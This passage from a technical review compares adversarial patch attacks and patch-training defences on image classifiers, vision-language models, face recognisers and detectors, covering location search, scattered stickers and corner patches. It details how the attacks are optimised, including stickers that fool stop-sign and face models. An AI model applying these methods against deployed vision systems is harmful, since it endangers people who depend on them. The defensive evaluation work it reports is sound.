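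Even this comparison isn't quite fair to the fixed-position model, because the fixed attack makes all 33 attempts at the same position, while the random attack can try up to 33 positions and needs only one to work. The random-position model is already used to varied placement, yet its error also rises when the attack changes from fixed to random, by 9.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 on traffic signs. The fixed-position model's error rises by 18.7 and 82.6 points. If the extra choice of positions helps the attacker equally against both models, unfamiliar placement accounts for roughly 9 points of the fixed-position model's rise on CIFAR-10 and 75 on traffic signs.

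Placing patches randomly during training removes most of the vulnerability to moved patches. A full-search attack raises the resulting model's error by only 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on traffic signs compared with a random attack. Training with full search improves results on CIFAR-10 much further, to 45.1 per cent under the strongest attack, but on traffic signs it is no better than training with random search.

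On CIFAR-10, the fixed-position model surprisingly has a higher error at its own position (63.4 per cent) than the model trained at random positions has there (51.0 per cent). This is probably because 25 steps of optimisation at a single spot produce a narrow range of patterns, so the model is never trained on the patterns that a longer attack finds. Doubling the training steps to 50 lowered its error at that spot to 45.3 per cent, which fits this explanation. The error at random positions was then 73.4 per cent, so stronger training at one position did not make the model robust at others.

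The patch-trained models gained this robustness with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Their error on clean CIFAR-10 images was between 8.7 and 10.1 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for the ordinary model.

### How much the attacker tries

With 50 steps and three attempts per image, the full-search attack gave the full-search model an error of 24.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, little more than half of the 45.1 per cent under the full set of attempts. Rao and colleagues varied the effort systematically for the random-position attack:

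| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fixed-position model | Random-position model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 attempts of 50 steps | 35.3 | 16.8 |
| 3 attempts of 100 steps | 43.3 | 18.1 |
| 3 attempts of 500 steps | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| 3 attempts of 1,000 steps | 73.9 | 57.2 |
| 30 attempts of 100 steps | 71.2 | 33.0 |

The last two attacks take the same total number of steps, 3,000 per image. Against the fixed-position model, many short attempts work almost as well as a few long ones. This would be expected if the model is weak at certain positions, because each attempt draws a new position and a weak one takes little optimisation to exploit. Against the random-position model, the long attempts do far better, so its remaining weakness seems to be more to patterns that are hard to find than to positions that were neglected in training.

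Errors were still rising steeply between 500 and 1,000 steps, so the worst-case error for these models is probably higher than any figure in the tables, including the 45.1 per cent.

A light attack also makes location search look more valuable. With three attempts of 50 steps, search raised the random-position model's error from 16.8 to 25.7 per cent, a rise of 8.9 points compared with 2.4 under the full attack. An attacker with 33 random starts has already sampled a good share of the 336 positions and has less need to search.

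### Search against longer optimisation

Full-search training may look better simply because its extra forward passes (runs of the network on an image) use more computation. Rao and colleagues checked this by allowing every variant 50 forward passes per training patch. Fixed and random placement could then use 50 optimisation steps, random search 25 and full search only 10. These are the errors under the full-search attack:

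| Training, 50 forward passes | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed position, 50 steps | 76.9 | 91.6 |
| Random position, 50 steps | 35.7 | 20.0 |
| Random search, 25 steps | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Full search, 10 steps | 56.5 | 23.2 |

On CIFAR-10, random placement with longer optimisation performs best by a wide margin. It also beats the original full-search model, which used 125 forward passes per patch and reached 45.1 per cent. On traffic signs, random search performs best of the four.

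The budget does not equalise total computation, because it leaves out backward passes, which compute the gradient. Every optimisation step needs one, and a backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. At that ratio, random placement with 50 steps uses the equivalent of 150 forward passes, while full search with 10 steps uses 70. Some of the advantage of random placement on CIFAR-10 may come from this extra computation.

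Each variant was also trained only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. On traffic signs, doubling the random-position model's training steps raised its error from 16.4 to 20.0 per cent, which is hard to explain except by such variation. The failure of fixed placement is too large and too consistent to be due to chance, but the ranking of random placement, random search and full search is much less certain.

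### Positions that stay vulnerable

Rao and colleagues also mapped where patches end up after the search. They ran 1,000 short full-search attacks from different starting positions, then drew one heatmap of all the final positions and another of only the successful ones. For the ordinary model and the one trained on random colours, a patch in nearly any permitted position could cause a wrong label. Against the patch-trained models, successful patches clustered in a few places, and many attacks ended at positions where the patch did not fool the model. In the example shown for the full-search model, all 1,000 attacks failed.

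Patch training therefore shrinks the area of an image where a patch attack succeeds, but it can leave small vulnerable areas that a test at one or two positions would miss. The empty map for the full-search model is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because each attack ran for only 10 steps and these models are vulnerable mainly to long attacks.

An attacker with a printed sticker can't tailor it to every image, so Rao and colleagues made universal patches, using the same randomly chosen position for all images. One patch, aimed at a single target class, gave an error of 74.8 per cent on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 9.1 per cent on the full-search model, close to the latter's error on clean images. Training on patches made for individual images can therefore protect against a universal patch, although this attack didn't search for the worst position.

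### The centre of the image

The protected centre leaves nearly half of all positions untested. Rao and colleagues found that even randomly coloured patches there lowered accuracy. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) put one blank 9×9 square on 32×32 signs. An ordinary network's error was about 3 per cent with the square at the border and 50 to 59 per cent with it over the centre, where it hides information such as the digits of a speed limit. A test of patch training at the centre would therefore need blank squares as a control.

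The centre isn't always the best place for an attacker's patch, though. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) compared placements on undefended traffic-sign models and found mixed results for the centre. Patches worked best on the image regions that most influenced the model's decision, as estimated by Grad-CAM.

The experiment also doesn't separate patches on the object from patches beside it, because the same border position may lie on the background in one CIFAR-10 photograph and on an animal's head in another. No attack used more than one square.

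Image size is another limit, because the search would depend much more on its starting position in a larger image. In a 224×224 image, a patch covering the same share of the area would be 56 pixels wide and have 28,561 possible positions instead of 625. Twenty-five shifts of two pixels would move it less than a quarter of the way across the image.

### Larger images

Later experiments on larger images fill some of these gaps, but none of those described below repeats the full comparison of training and test placements. In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) trained standard ImageNet classifiers on patches from a generator, a second neural network that produces a patch in one pass instead of through minutes of optimisation. They trained the classifier and the generator alternately. The training patches were round, covered 1 to 25 per cent of the image, were rotated by up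 to 45 degrees and could lie anywhere, including the centre.

The test patches also lay at random positions anywhere in the image, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. When the patches covered 10 per cent of the image and the attacker had optimised them against the defended network, a defended VGG-19 classified 41.0 per cent of images correctly. An undefended VGG-19 classified 4.1 per cent correctly. With patches covering 25 per cent of the image, the figures were 14.7 and 0.6 per cent. The undefended network's accuracy on clean images was 69.2 per cent. Random placement in training therefore helps on large images too, though much less against very large patches.

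Patch positions in training and testing came from the same range, so these results don't measure transfer to unfamiliar positions. Gittings and colleagues also photographed a printed patch "on or around" real objects. Across 126 photographs, the undefended network gave the attacker's chosen label 84 times and the correct label 9 times, while the defended network gave the attacker's label 5 times and the correct label 71 times. This is encouraging for patches beside an object, but the results aren't broken down by whether the patch was on the object or next to it.

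One random position per image is also a mild test, as work on undefended classifiers shows. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten ready-made 50×50 patches and tried them on 127 ImageNet models. They shifted each patch by at most 68 pixels from the centre, so it never came within 19 pixels of the image's edge, which is almost the reverse of Rao and colleagues' rule. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted patches from this set across a dense grid of positions. At a random position, one of the patches fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 39 per cent of the images the model normally got right. For 84 per cent of such images, at least one position on the grid worked. An attacker who can choose the position may therefore succeed about twice as often as a random-placement test suggests, even without changing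 the pattern.

Kimhi and colleagues also placed the patch where a separate model was most confident of seeing an object. This raised its success modestly over random placement, from 39 to 46 per cent. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, success rose from 36 to 39 per cent, but that model had trained on faint noise across the whole image, not on patches. None of the model groups that Pintor and colleagues describe consists of patch-trained models either.

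Li and Ji (2021) argue in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* that training with patches at fixed or random positions limits robustness. They built a generator that chooses the pattern and position together for each image. On undefended face classifiers, patches covering 2 per cent of the pixels succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time at learned positions and 58.8 per cent at random ones. An ImageNet model trained with this generator kept 53.2 per cent accuracy against a different attack with patches covering 5 per cent of the image, while two versions of Wu and colleagues' rectangle training kept 47.3 and 50.6 per cent. But rectangle training also searches for damaging positions, and the generator also changes how the patterns are produced, so the gain can't be attributed to placement. Training a model with the same generator at random positions would have isolated the effect of placement.

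### Faces: placement or pattern?

*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) reports that adversarial training cut the success rate of Li and Ji's attack on the face recognition model FaceNet from 100 to 51.5 per cent. The success rate of another attack, which keeps patches off the eyes, nose and mouth, fell only from 96.7 to 94.0 per cent. The paper's explanation is that Li and Ji's patches cluster on those features, while the other attack's patches range over the rest of the face.

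This fits the traffic-sign result but is much weaker evidence, because the two attacks also differ in how they make the pattern and how much access they have to the model, and because the description of the training is ambiguous. If both attacks were tested on a model trained on Li and Ji's patches, the second result shows poor transfer to new positions. If each was tested on a model trained on its own patches, the second result shows that training failed even on familiar placements.

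*Adversarial Sticker* (2021) describes an experiment that changes the pattern instead. The attacker uses an ordinary sticker with a fixed design and searches only for a position and rotation on the face that will fool the model. Training on examples with the same sticker lowered the attack's success by 16 to 19 percentage points across three recognition models, while training on a different sticker lowered it by only 2 to 3. The attacker could search for a good position in both cases, so the unfamiliar design accounts for most of the lost protection. The designs were not optimised pixel by pixel, and training on only one is an extreme case, but the result is a reason to be cautious about Rao and colleagues' suggestion that location matters more than content.

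## Experiments that add patches on image classifiers

Splitting a patch into pieces makes the attack stronger against some classifiers and weaker against others, even if they were not trained to resist patches. A test of a patch-trained classifier with several patches therefore needs an ordinary classifier as a baseline. It also needs to keep the total patch area constant, but in most experiments with several patches the area grows with the number of patches.

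### Scattered pixels on ordinary models

*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) is an early comparison of scattered and contiguous perturbations with equal pixel budgets. The attacks changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels of an image, which could either lie anywhere or had to form a solid square, a row, a column or a diagonal. The targets were four multimodal models, which pick the caption that best fits an image, and two ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Each model was attacked on 100 photographs that it normally got right.

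The attacker could see only the probabilities the model gave each label. It used an evolutionary search that began with 300 random candidates, each a list of pixel positions and colours. In every round, the search mixed existing candidates into 300 new ones and kept the best 300 of the 600. After 100 rounds, the search had sent about 30,000 images to the model.

When the attacker aimed for one particular wrong label, 16 scattered pixels fooled CLIP, a widely used multimodal model, on 68 per cent of images, while a solid 4×4 square fooled it on 50 per cent. With four pixels, the rates were 50 per cent when scattered and 33 per cent as a square. Scattered pixels also did better on the multimodal model GroupViT and on both ordinary classifiers, ResNet-50 and VAN-base. On AltCLIP, scattering worked better with 4 and 9 pixels, but the square worked slightly better with 16. The square did better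 on ALIGN, where nine pixels succeeded on 71 per cent of images as a square and 64 per cent when scattered.

The scattered search must have missed good arrangements on ALIGN, where squares did better, because pixels that can lie anywhere can also form a square. It had more possibilities to search, since 16 free pixels have 80 adjustable numbers (two coordinates and three colour values each) and a 4×4 square has only 50. But squares also seem unusually effective against ALIGN. Even without any evolution, 4×4 squares with random colours and positions made it choose a wrong label on 85 per cent of images. On GroupViT, by contrast, random scattered pixels beat random squares by about 10 points.

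Botocan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models process images. ALIGN uses a convolutional network with 3×3 filters, and the square's success rose most steeply when the square grew from 2×2 to 3×3 pixels. This resembles the toy model with four-pixel units, where only a block could push a unit over its threshold. CLIP and GroupViT are vision transformers, which cut the image into tiles and relate the tiles to each other. Sixteen scattered pixels can alter 16 tiles, while a 4×4 square can alter at most four. But the explanation is incomplete, because ResNet-50 is also convolutional and scattered pixels worked better on it.

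The success of scattered-pixel attacks depends heavily on which pixels the attacker changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, developed a random search to choose them. In each round, the search swaps some of the changed pixels for others, gives the new ones random extreme colours and keeps the swap only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. With 50 pixels changed, about 0.1 per cent of the image, the robust test error was 98.2 and 95.8 per cent on ordinary VGG and ResNet-50 networks respectively. A gradient-based attack with full access to the same networks reached only 87.0 and 81.2 per cent.

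The gradient is useful for adjusting a pixel's colour but poor for choosing which pixels to change. A test of scattered patches can therefore make a model look robust only because the search for positions was weak. Croce and colleagues found a similar gap on two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against faint noise. With 24 pixels, random search produced error rates of 85.7 and 81.0 per cent, compared with 68.7 and 72.7 per cent for the gradient-based attack.

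*Sparse-RS* also covers solid 20×20 patches, but these contain 400 pixels, eight times as many as the 50 scattered ones. Only Botocan and colleagues' experiment directly compares the same pixel budget kept together and split up, and its largest budget was about 0.03 per cent of the image. Four printed stickers are larger than 16 scattered pixels, and each sticker is also a solid block that can trigger local filters.

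### One sticker or two

In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) put one or two plain stickers on Street View images of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. Their target was an ordinary network that classifies US road signs. The stickers were solid black or white rectangles, so the attacker could choose only their colour, size and position, and the position had to be the same on all three signs. The score was the network's average confidence in its wrong labels, with a correctly classified sign counting as zero.

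The best single black sticker scored 80.2 per cent, while the best pair of black stickers scored 63.7 per cent. The single sticker covered 20 per cent of the sign's width times its height, and the pair covered 22.5 per cent. Etim and Szefer list scores for every sticker size in steps of 5 per cent, so readers can also compare exactly equal areas. For example, two 25×25 stickers have the same area as one 25×50 or one 50×25 sticker.

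| Size of each sticker in the pair | Total area | Two black stickers | One black sticker with the same area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15×20 | 6% | 17.1 | 27.0 or 36.3 |
| 20×20 | 8% | 29.9 | 35.2 or 43.1 |
| 20×25 | 10% | 35.9 | 53.1 or 54.1 |
| 25×25 | 12.5% | 42.2 | 57.2 or 72.3 |

The single sticker scored higher in all 26 such comparisons with pairs whose sides were up to 25 per cent, but not in every comparison with longer-sided pairs. The search probably didn't allow the stickers in a pair to touch, because two 25×25 stickers placed edge to edge would form the single 25×50 sticker and get the same score. If so, these comparisons show that separating the two halves weakened the attack.

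Colour can reverse the result. A black sticker and a white sticker used together, each 10×45, scored 55.4 per cent, while a single black sticker with the same total area scored at most 50.0 per cent. The attacker gained from the contrast between black and white, which a single plain sticker can't provide, so this is little evidence of how the number of patches matters.

The experiment used only three images and one network. A black rectangle covering a fifth of a sign hides much of what makes the sign readable, so these scores reflect ordinary obstruction as well as any weakness specific to adversarial patches.

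### One to four patches on vision-language models

The attack by Ai and colleagues changes up to four cells of a grid laid over the image. It doesn't hold area constant either, but they report enough combinations of cell size and number to separate the effects of the two a little. The attacker sees only the model's text answer. The attack first blanks out each cell in turn and ranks the cells by how much the answer changes. It then fills the most sensitive cell with noise and adjusts the noise for 100 rounds. If the answer still isn't close enough to the attacker's chosen text, the attack moves on to the next cell.

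These are Ai and colleagues' similarity scores for the classification task, where higher is better for the attacker:

| Model | One cell, 7×7 grid | Two cells, 7×7 grid | Three cells, 7×7 grid | Four cells, 9×9 grid | Four random cells, 7×7 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of image changed | 2.0% | 4.1% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.678 | 0.749 | 0.822 | 0.849 | 0.714 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.649 | 0.761 | 0.815 | 0.834 | 0.696 |
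| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.626 | 0.757 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.729 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.681 | 0.772 | 0.810 | 0.827 | 0.688 |

Four small cells match or beat three larger ones on every model, although they cover less of the image. The same holds for captioning and answering questions. This favours splitting the patch into more cells, but each extra cell also adds 100 rounds of optimisation, so four cells can receive a third more optimisation than three.

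Much depends on which cells are chosen. On three of the four models, four randomly chosen cells did only slightly better than the single most sensitive cell, despite covering four times the area. An attacker who can split a patch may therefore gain mainly from reaching several sensitive places at once, as on the 16-pixel strip.

In most of these experiments, Ai and colleagues also limited the change at each pixel to 16 steps out of 255. A printed patch has no such limit, so a real patch the size of one cell may be stronger than a single cell was here. The chosen cells could be adjacent, so some of the "four-patch" attacks may have used one larger patch.

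### Corner patches against smoothing defences

*Filtered-ViT* has the most useful comparison of split and unsplit budgets on defended classifiers. Its four models are all smoothing defences, which classify many partial views of an image and combine the results, much like the column-band method of Levine and Feizi. None of the four is patch-trained. Smoothed-ViT and Filtered-ViT use vision transformers, ECViT combines a transformer with convolutional layers, and the fourth model is a smoothed ResNet-50.

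The patches came from LaVAN, an attack that uses gradients to raise the score of the attacker's chosen label and lower that of the original one. The experimenters put one to four patches in the corners of ImageNet photographs, each covering 1 per cent of the image, so the total area grew with the number. They also tested single patches of 2, 3 and 4 per cent, and these provide the missing equal-area comparison. The robust accuracies in *Filtered-ViT*, in per cent, were:

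| Patches | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT | ECViT | Smoothed ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2 | 43.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| Two of 1% | 51.9 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 29.7 |
| One of 2% | 46.7 | 40.1 | 32.5 | 28.6 |
| Three of 1% | 48.4 | 39.9 | 29.8 | 23.5 |
| One of 3% | 40.2 | 38.4 | 27.0 | 21.1 |
| Four of 1% | 46.3 | 31.2 | 23.2 | 18.3 |
| One of 4% | 36.7 | 35.3 | 24.7 | 20.1 |

Smoothed-ViT lost 12.6 points, ECViT 13.7 and the smoothed ResNet-50 11.9 when the number of patches rose from one to four. Most of this loss comes from the larger total patch area, since the same models lost 8.5, 12.2 and 10.1 points when a single patch grew from 1 to 4 per cent.

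When the patched area was 2 or 3 per cent of the image, splitting it into separate patches made all four models more accurate. The three baselines did worse against separate patches only at 4 per cent, by 4.1, 1.5 and 1.8 points. Filtered-ViT did 9.6 points better against four small patches than against one large one, so its accuracy of 46.3 per cent under four patches is partly a result of the patches being small.

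The experimenters' measure of robustness may also favour small patches. An image counts as robustly classified only if the correct class wins the vote by a margin that depends on how many partial views a patch can touch. That margin grows with the patch's width, but the definition doesn't adjust it for the number of patches. A proper guarantee would need a larger margin for each added patch, as the vote counts for column bands showed. If the experimenters used the single-patch margin throughout, they required a smaller margin for four 1 per cent patches than for one 4 per cent patch.

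Oddly, accuracy on clean images also changed with the number of patches, although a clean image contains no patch. For Smoothed-ViT, it fell from 77.8 per cent in the one-patch setting to 63.3 per cent in the four-patch setting. Something other than the attack must have differed between the settings, so small gaps in the table deserve little weight.

The test also doesn't appear to be adaptive, because *Filtered-ViT* describes no attack that optimises the patch through the model's median filter. This filter runs before the smoothing step and replaces each pixel's colour with one typical of its surroundings. Its windows are at most seven pixels wide, while a 1 per cent patch on a 224×224 image is about 22 pixels wide, so a window in the middle of the patch contains only patch pixels. The filter can blur fine noise there but can't restore the original picture. An attacker who knew about the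 filter could therefore try broader areas of colour that survive the blurring.

### Training on one rectangle, testing on several stickers

Wu and colleagues ran one of the few tests of a patch-trained classifier against several patches at once. They applied their single-rectangle training, called Defense against Occlusion Attacks, to a small network that sorts 32×32 images of US road signs into 16 classes. The rectangles measured 7×7 or 10×5 pixels, about 5 per cent of the image. They then attacked the network with a group of small stickers on 40 stop signs.

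During training, one of two search methods chose where to place the grey rectangle. Exhaustive search tries positions two pixels apart across the whole image. Gradient-guided search needs far fewer runs of the network. It computes the gradient once on the clean image, adds up the squared gradient values under the rectangle at each position and tries only the ten positions with the highest sums. It can miss good positions because the gradient describes the effect of small changes to the image, and the rectangle makes large ones.

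Once the position was fixed, they optimised the pattern for 7, 20, 30 or 50 rounds. The table gives the accuracy on the 40 stop signs, in per cent, for the best version of each method in Wu and colleagues' tests:

| Training | No attack | 10 attack steps | 100 attack steps | 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 25 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 97.5 | 57.5 | 45 | 42.5 |
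| Randomised smoothing | 100 | 70 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| One 7×7 square, gradient-guided search | 100 | 85 | 85.5 | 84 |
| One 7×7 square, exhaustive search | 100 | 92 | 92 | 90.5 |

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote among their labels. It did better than training on faint noise, but both did far worse than training on a single square. The square-trained networks' accuracy barely fell between 10 and 1,000 attack steps, so optimising the same stickers for longer would probably gain little.

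The figure of 90.5 per cent is the best of 16 versions of patch training. Their accuracies after 1,000 attack steps were:

| Training rectangle and search | 7 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, exhaustive | 85 | 79 | 90.5 | 88.5 |
| 7×7, gradient-guided | 79.5 | 83 | 84 | 81.5 |
| 10×5, exhaustive | 71 | 85 | 82.5 | 73.5 |
| 10×5, gradient-guided | 78 | 80.5 | 81 | 81.5 |

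The average is 81.5 per cent, which is a fairer estimate of what this kind of training achieves. The differences between versions follow no clear pattern, and more rounds of optimisation often made the result worse. With only 40 signs, chance could easily produce gaps of several points. For example, a measured accuracy of 90.5 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 78 to 96. Still, even the worst version beat the ordinary network by 46 points and randomised smoothing by 8.5, so the training clearly helps.

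The implications for scattered patches are less clear, because the test used a sticker layout made for another network. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed the layout in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They first optimised changes across the whole surface of the sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. They then put the stickers on those places and optimised the pattern again. With their black and white stickers on a real stop sign, an undefended network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 lab photographs and in 84.8 per cent of the frames filmed from a moving car.

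Those positions were the weak spots of an undefended network. Patch training may have moved them, and Wu and colleagues' attacker never searched for new ones. An attacker who could move a single patch did much better against Rao and colleagues' patch-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers than one whose patch had a fixed position. The stickers also seem to be a mild attack, since the ordinary network still recognised a quarter of the signs after 1,000 steps.

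The areas are another gap. Wu and colleagues describe the layout as "a collection of small rectangles", but neither they nor Eykholt and colleagues give the number of rectangles or their total area. The stickers may have covered more or less of the image than the 49 pixels of the training square. A separate test suggests that the defence doesn't depend on an exact match in area. Wu and colleagues attacked the network with one universal square patch at random positions and gradually enlarged it:

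| Share of image covered by one patch | Ordinary network | Network trained on one 7×7 square |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.9 | 90.7 |
| 10% | 58.6 | 88.4 |
| 15% | 40.7 | 81.8 |
| 20% | 33.1 | 72.3 |
| 25% | 22.5 | 58.7 |

Accuracy was only 18 points lower with a patch four times the area of the training square than with a patch of about the training size. The stickers could therefore have been much larger than the training square without defeating the network. But these patches were universal, so they were weaker than patterns made for each image.

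Testing only on stop signs could also favour the square-trained networks. They were less accurate overall on clean images from the 16 classes, where the version with exhaustive search reached 92.5 per cent, compared with 98.7 per cent for the ordinary network. If some of the extra errors came from labelling other signs as stop signs, that bias would help in a test where "stop" is always the right answer. Attacking signs from every class would rule this out.

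Wu and colleagues also pasted the stickers in digitally, but this is the least serious limitation, because printed stickers would probably have been less harmful.

### Three stickers on a face

A broader test of the same defence gave mixed results. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) retrained five face recognition networks with Wu and colleagues' single-rectangle method. Each network had to identify 100 people and was tested on one photograph of each. The attacker covered part of the face with three separate stickers, a pair of eyeglass frames or a face mask with a coloured grid. The stickers were on the forehead and both cheeks, and together covered about 20 per cent of the image.

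Before retraining, an attacker with full knowledge of the network succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time with each of the three accessories. After retraining, one network, VGGFace, correctly identified more than 70 per cent of the people wearing stickers and did similarly well against the eyeglass frames, but the face mask still fooled it. On another network, FaceNet, by contrast, the mask's success rate fell from 100 to 24 per cent, while the stickers and frames remained considerably more effective.

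Separate regions do not seem to be the main problem for a network trained on one rectangle, because the three stickers were not much harder to resist than the frames, which form one connected region. The retrained VGGFace resisted both, and the retrained FaceNet was weaker against both. The mask is also a single region, yet it succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against four of the five retrained networks.

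The mask probably worked so well because of its size and position. It covered the nose and mouth and, before the software fitted it to the face, measured 160×80 pixels on a 224×224 image, about a quarter of the area. Its pattern was coarse, with only 128 coloured cells. Tong and colleagues didn't report a test with a plain mask, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from hiding half the face.

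Neither the face test nor the stop-sign test compares several patches with one patch of the same total area. The closest single-patch comparison for the three stickers is in Wu and colleagues' own VGGFace experiments, where one square patch covered 20 per cent of the image. Two networks trained with exhaustive search kept 81.2 and 63.2 per cent accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 9.8 per cent. Accuracy under three stickers was more than 70 per cent, in the same range as the two trained networks. The comparison is rough, because Wu and colleagues used ten people instead of 100, and their patch was universal and aimed at a chosen identity. Tong and colleagues optimised the stickers for each photograph and accepted any wrong identity, which makes the attack easier. Even so, VGGFace remained largely robust when the patch area was split into three pieces.

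However, the stickers were in the same positions on every face and avoided the eyes, nose and mouth. An attacker who could move three pieces independently might find combinations that training on single rectangles didn't cover. To test this on small images, researchers could attack Rao and colleagues' existing patch-trained classifiers with one 8×8 square and with four 4×4 squares, using the same location search and number of attempts for both.

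## Scattered and off-object patches against ordinary detectors

A patch can hide an object from a detector without touching the object. Researchers have done this with squares in the corner of a photograph, and have also hidden objects by scattering thin lines over less than 1 per cent of the pixels. They attacked ordinary detectors with no patch training, so the results show that both threats exist but not how much patch training would help.

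### How a distant patch reaches an object

Many of these attacks target YOLO, a family of fast detectors. YOLO lays a grid over the image and predicts several boxes for each cell. Every box has an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object, and a probability for each class. The detector multiplies the two to get the box's score for that class. A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.8 scores 0.72, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If a patch lowers the person probability to 0.1, the score falls to 0.09 and the person disappears from the output, even though the box is still in the right place.

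A patch elsewhere in the image can change that probability because the network computes all its predictions in one pass over the whole image. With a 416×416 image, the last layers of YOLOv2 work on a grid of 13×13 cells. A 3×3 filter on this grid combines each cell with its neighbours, so every such layer extends the area that a prediction depends on, called its receptive field, by one cell in each direction. After six such layers, the prediction for the middle cell depends on the entire grid. R-CNN, an older and much slower detector, cut out each candidate region and classified it separately, so pixels outside the region couldn't affect its label.

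A wide receptive field lets distant parts of an image influence a detection, and training teaches the network to use them. Boats are usually on water, for example, so a detector that takes the water into account will make fewer mistakes. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues argue in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) that attackers exploit this learned use of context. When the researchers narrowed the filters in YOLOv2's later layers to a single cell, a patch in the corner stopped having any effect, but accuracy on clean images also fell by 17 points. Part of that fall may be due to the smaller network rather than the loss of context.

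Heatmaps support the same conclusion. *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used Grad-CAM to estimate which parts of an aerial photograph influenced the detection of aircraft, and found that the ground around the aircraft mattered as well as the aircraft.

### Missed objects and false boxes

A detector can have a low AP even if it finds every object. Suppose 100 images contain one person each, and a detector finds all 100 without any false boxes, for an AP of 1. An attacker then adds a patch that produces nine false "person" boxes per image, all with higher confidence than the correct ones. The detector still finds everyone, but it also reports 900 false boxes, so precision drops to 10 per cent and AP to about 0.1. A blindness attack that hid 90 of the 100 people would give roughly the same AP.

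The difference matters for off-object patches because a patch can produce false boxes at its own location without any long-range influence. It only has to make the cells it covers detect an object. To show that a patch acts at a distance, an experimenter has to measure missed objects, or at least remove the false boxes at the patch before computing AP.

### A patch in the corner

Saha and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 with a 100×100 patch near the top-left corner of 416×416 images, where it covered just under 6 per cent of the area. They used images from PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. For each class, they kept only the images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch, and they ignored any false boxes at the patch. The attack aimed to make the detector miss objects of the chosen class by lowering that class's probability where those objects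 were. It did not target objectness.

In the first experiment, they optimised a separate patch for each image, starting from a black square and running up to 250 rounds. The table gives AP in per cent for the mean over all classes and for four individual ones:

| Patch in the corner | Mean | Aeroplane | Train | Person | Dining table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.04 | 75.05 | 83.30 | 75.62 | 76.32 |
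| White square | 76.33 | 75.30 | 84.82 | 75.69 | 76.99 |
| Random noise | 76.20 | 75.00 | 84.78 | 75.60 | 76.96 |
| Adversarial | 55.42 | 40.89 | 47.96 | 59.87 | 71.27 |

The white square, the noise and an out-of-context picture in the same place all had practically no effect; the mean with the picture was 75.93. Losing a corner of the scene or adding clutter therefore cannot explain the drop of more than 20 points, which must come from the adversarial pattern. Because the patch never covered an object of the class under attack, the pattern must have acted from a distance.

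Universal patches did as much damage as patches made for single images. Saha and colleagues optimised one patch per class on half of the images and tested it on the other half, where mAP fell from 76.85 to 56.24 per cent. The universal patches had far more optimisation, with 100 passes over the training images, which may be why they were no weaker. The effect again varied widely by class, with AP falling from 79.25 to 29.66 per cent for aeroplanes but barely changing for dining tables. Part of the reason may be that aeroplanes often appear against a plain sky, where little else competes with the patch. But the test sets for most classes were also small, with only 68 images for aeroplanes.

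They then tried universal patches on KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. The top-left corner of these images almost never contains a car or a pedestrian, since both are usually near the ground. AP fell from 59.0 to 31.8 per cent for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 per cent for people.

These figures don't directly show what share of objects the detector missed, because the evaluation counted every detection with a confidence above 0.005. A pedestrian detected with 1 per cent confidence still counted as found. Practical systems use much higher thresholds, so they would probably miss more objects than the AP indicates. Saha and colleagues also tested only one patch position and don't break the results down by distance, so it isn't clear how quickly the effect fades. All the patches were digital.

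### DPatch and its successor

*DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reported much larger drops from an earlier attack, but they are weaker evidence that a patch can affect the detection of distant objects. The researchers attacked an early version of YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. Its first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and its second classifies them using features that the network has computed once for the whole image. The standard patch was a 40×40 square in the top-left corner. They optimised it so that the detector would treat the patch as the only object in the picture.

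The patch cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 2.90 per cent. For YOLO, Liu and colleagues report a fall from 65.70 per cent to zero, though their scores for the individual classes average 3.4 per cent. They also found that the detectors' candidate regions were spread over the whole picture without the patch but gathered in the corner with it. This suggests a second way for a distant patch to hide objects. Faster R-CNN passes only a limited number of the highest-scoring regions to its second stage, so a patch that attracts enough of them could crowd out the real objects.

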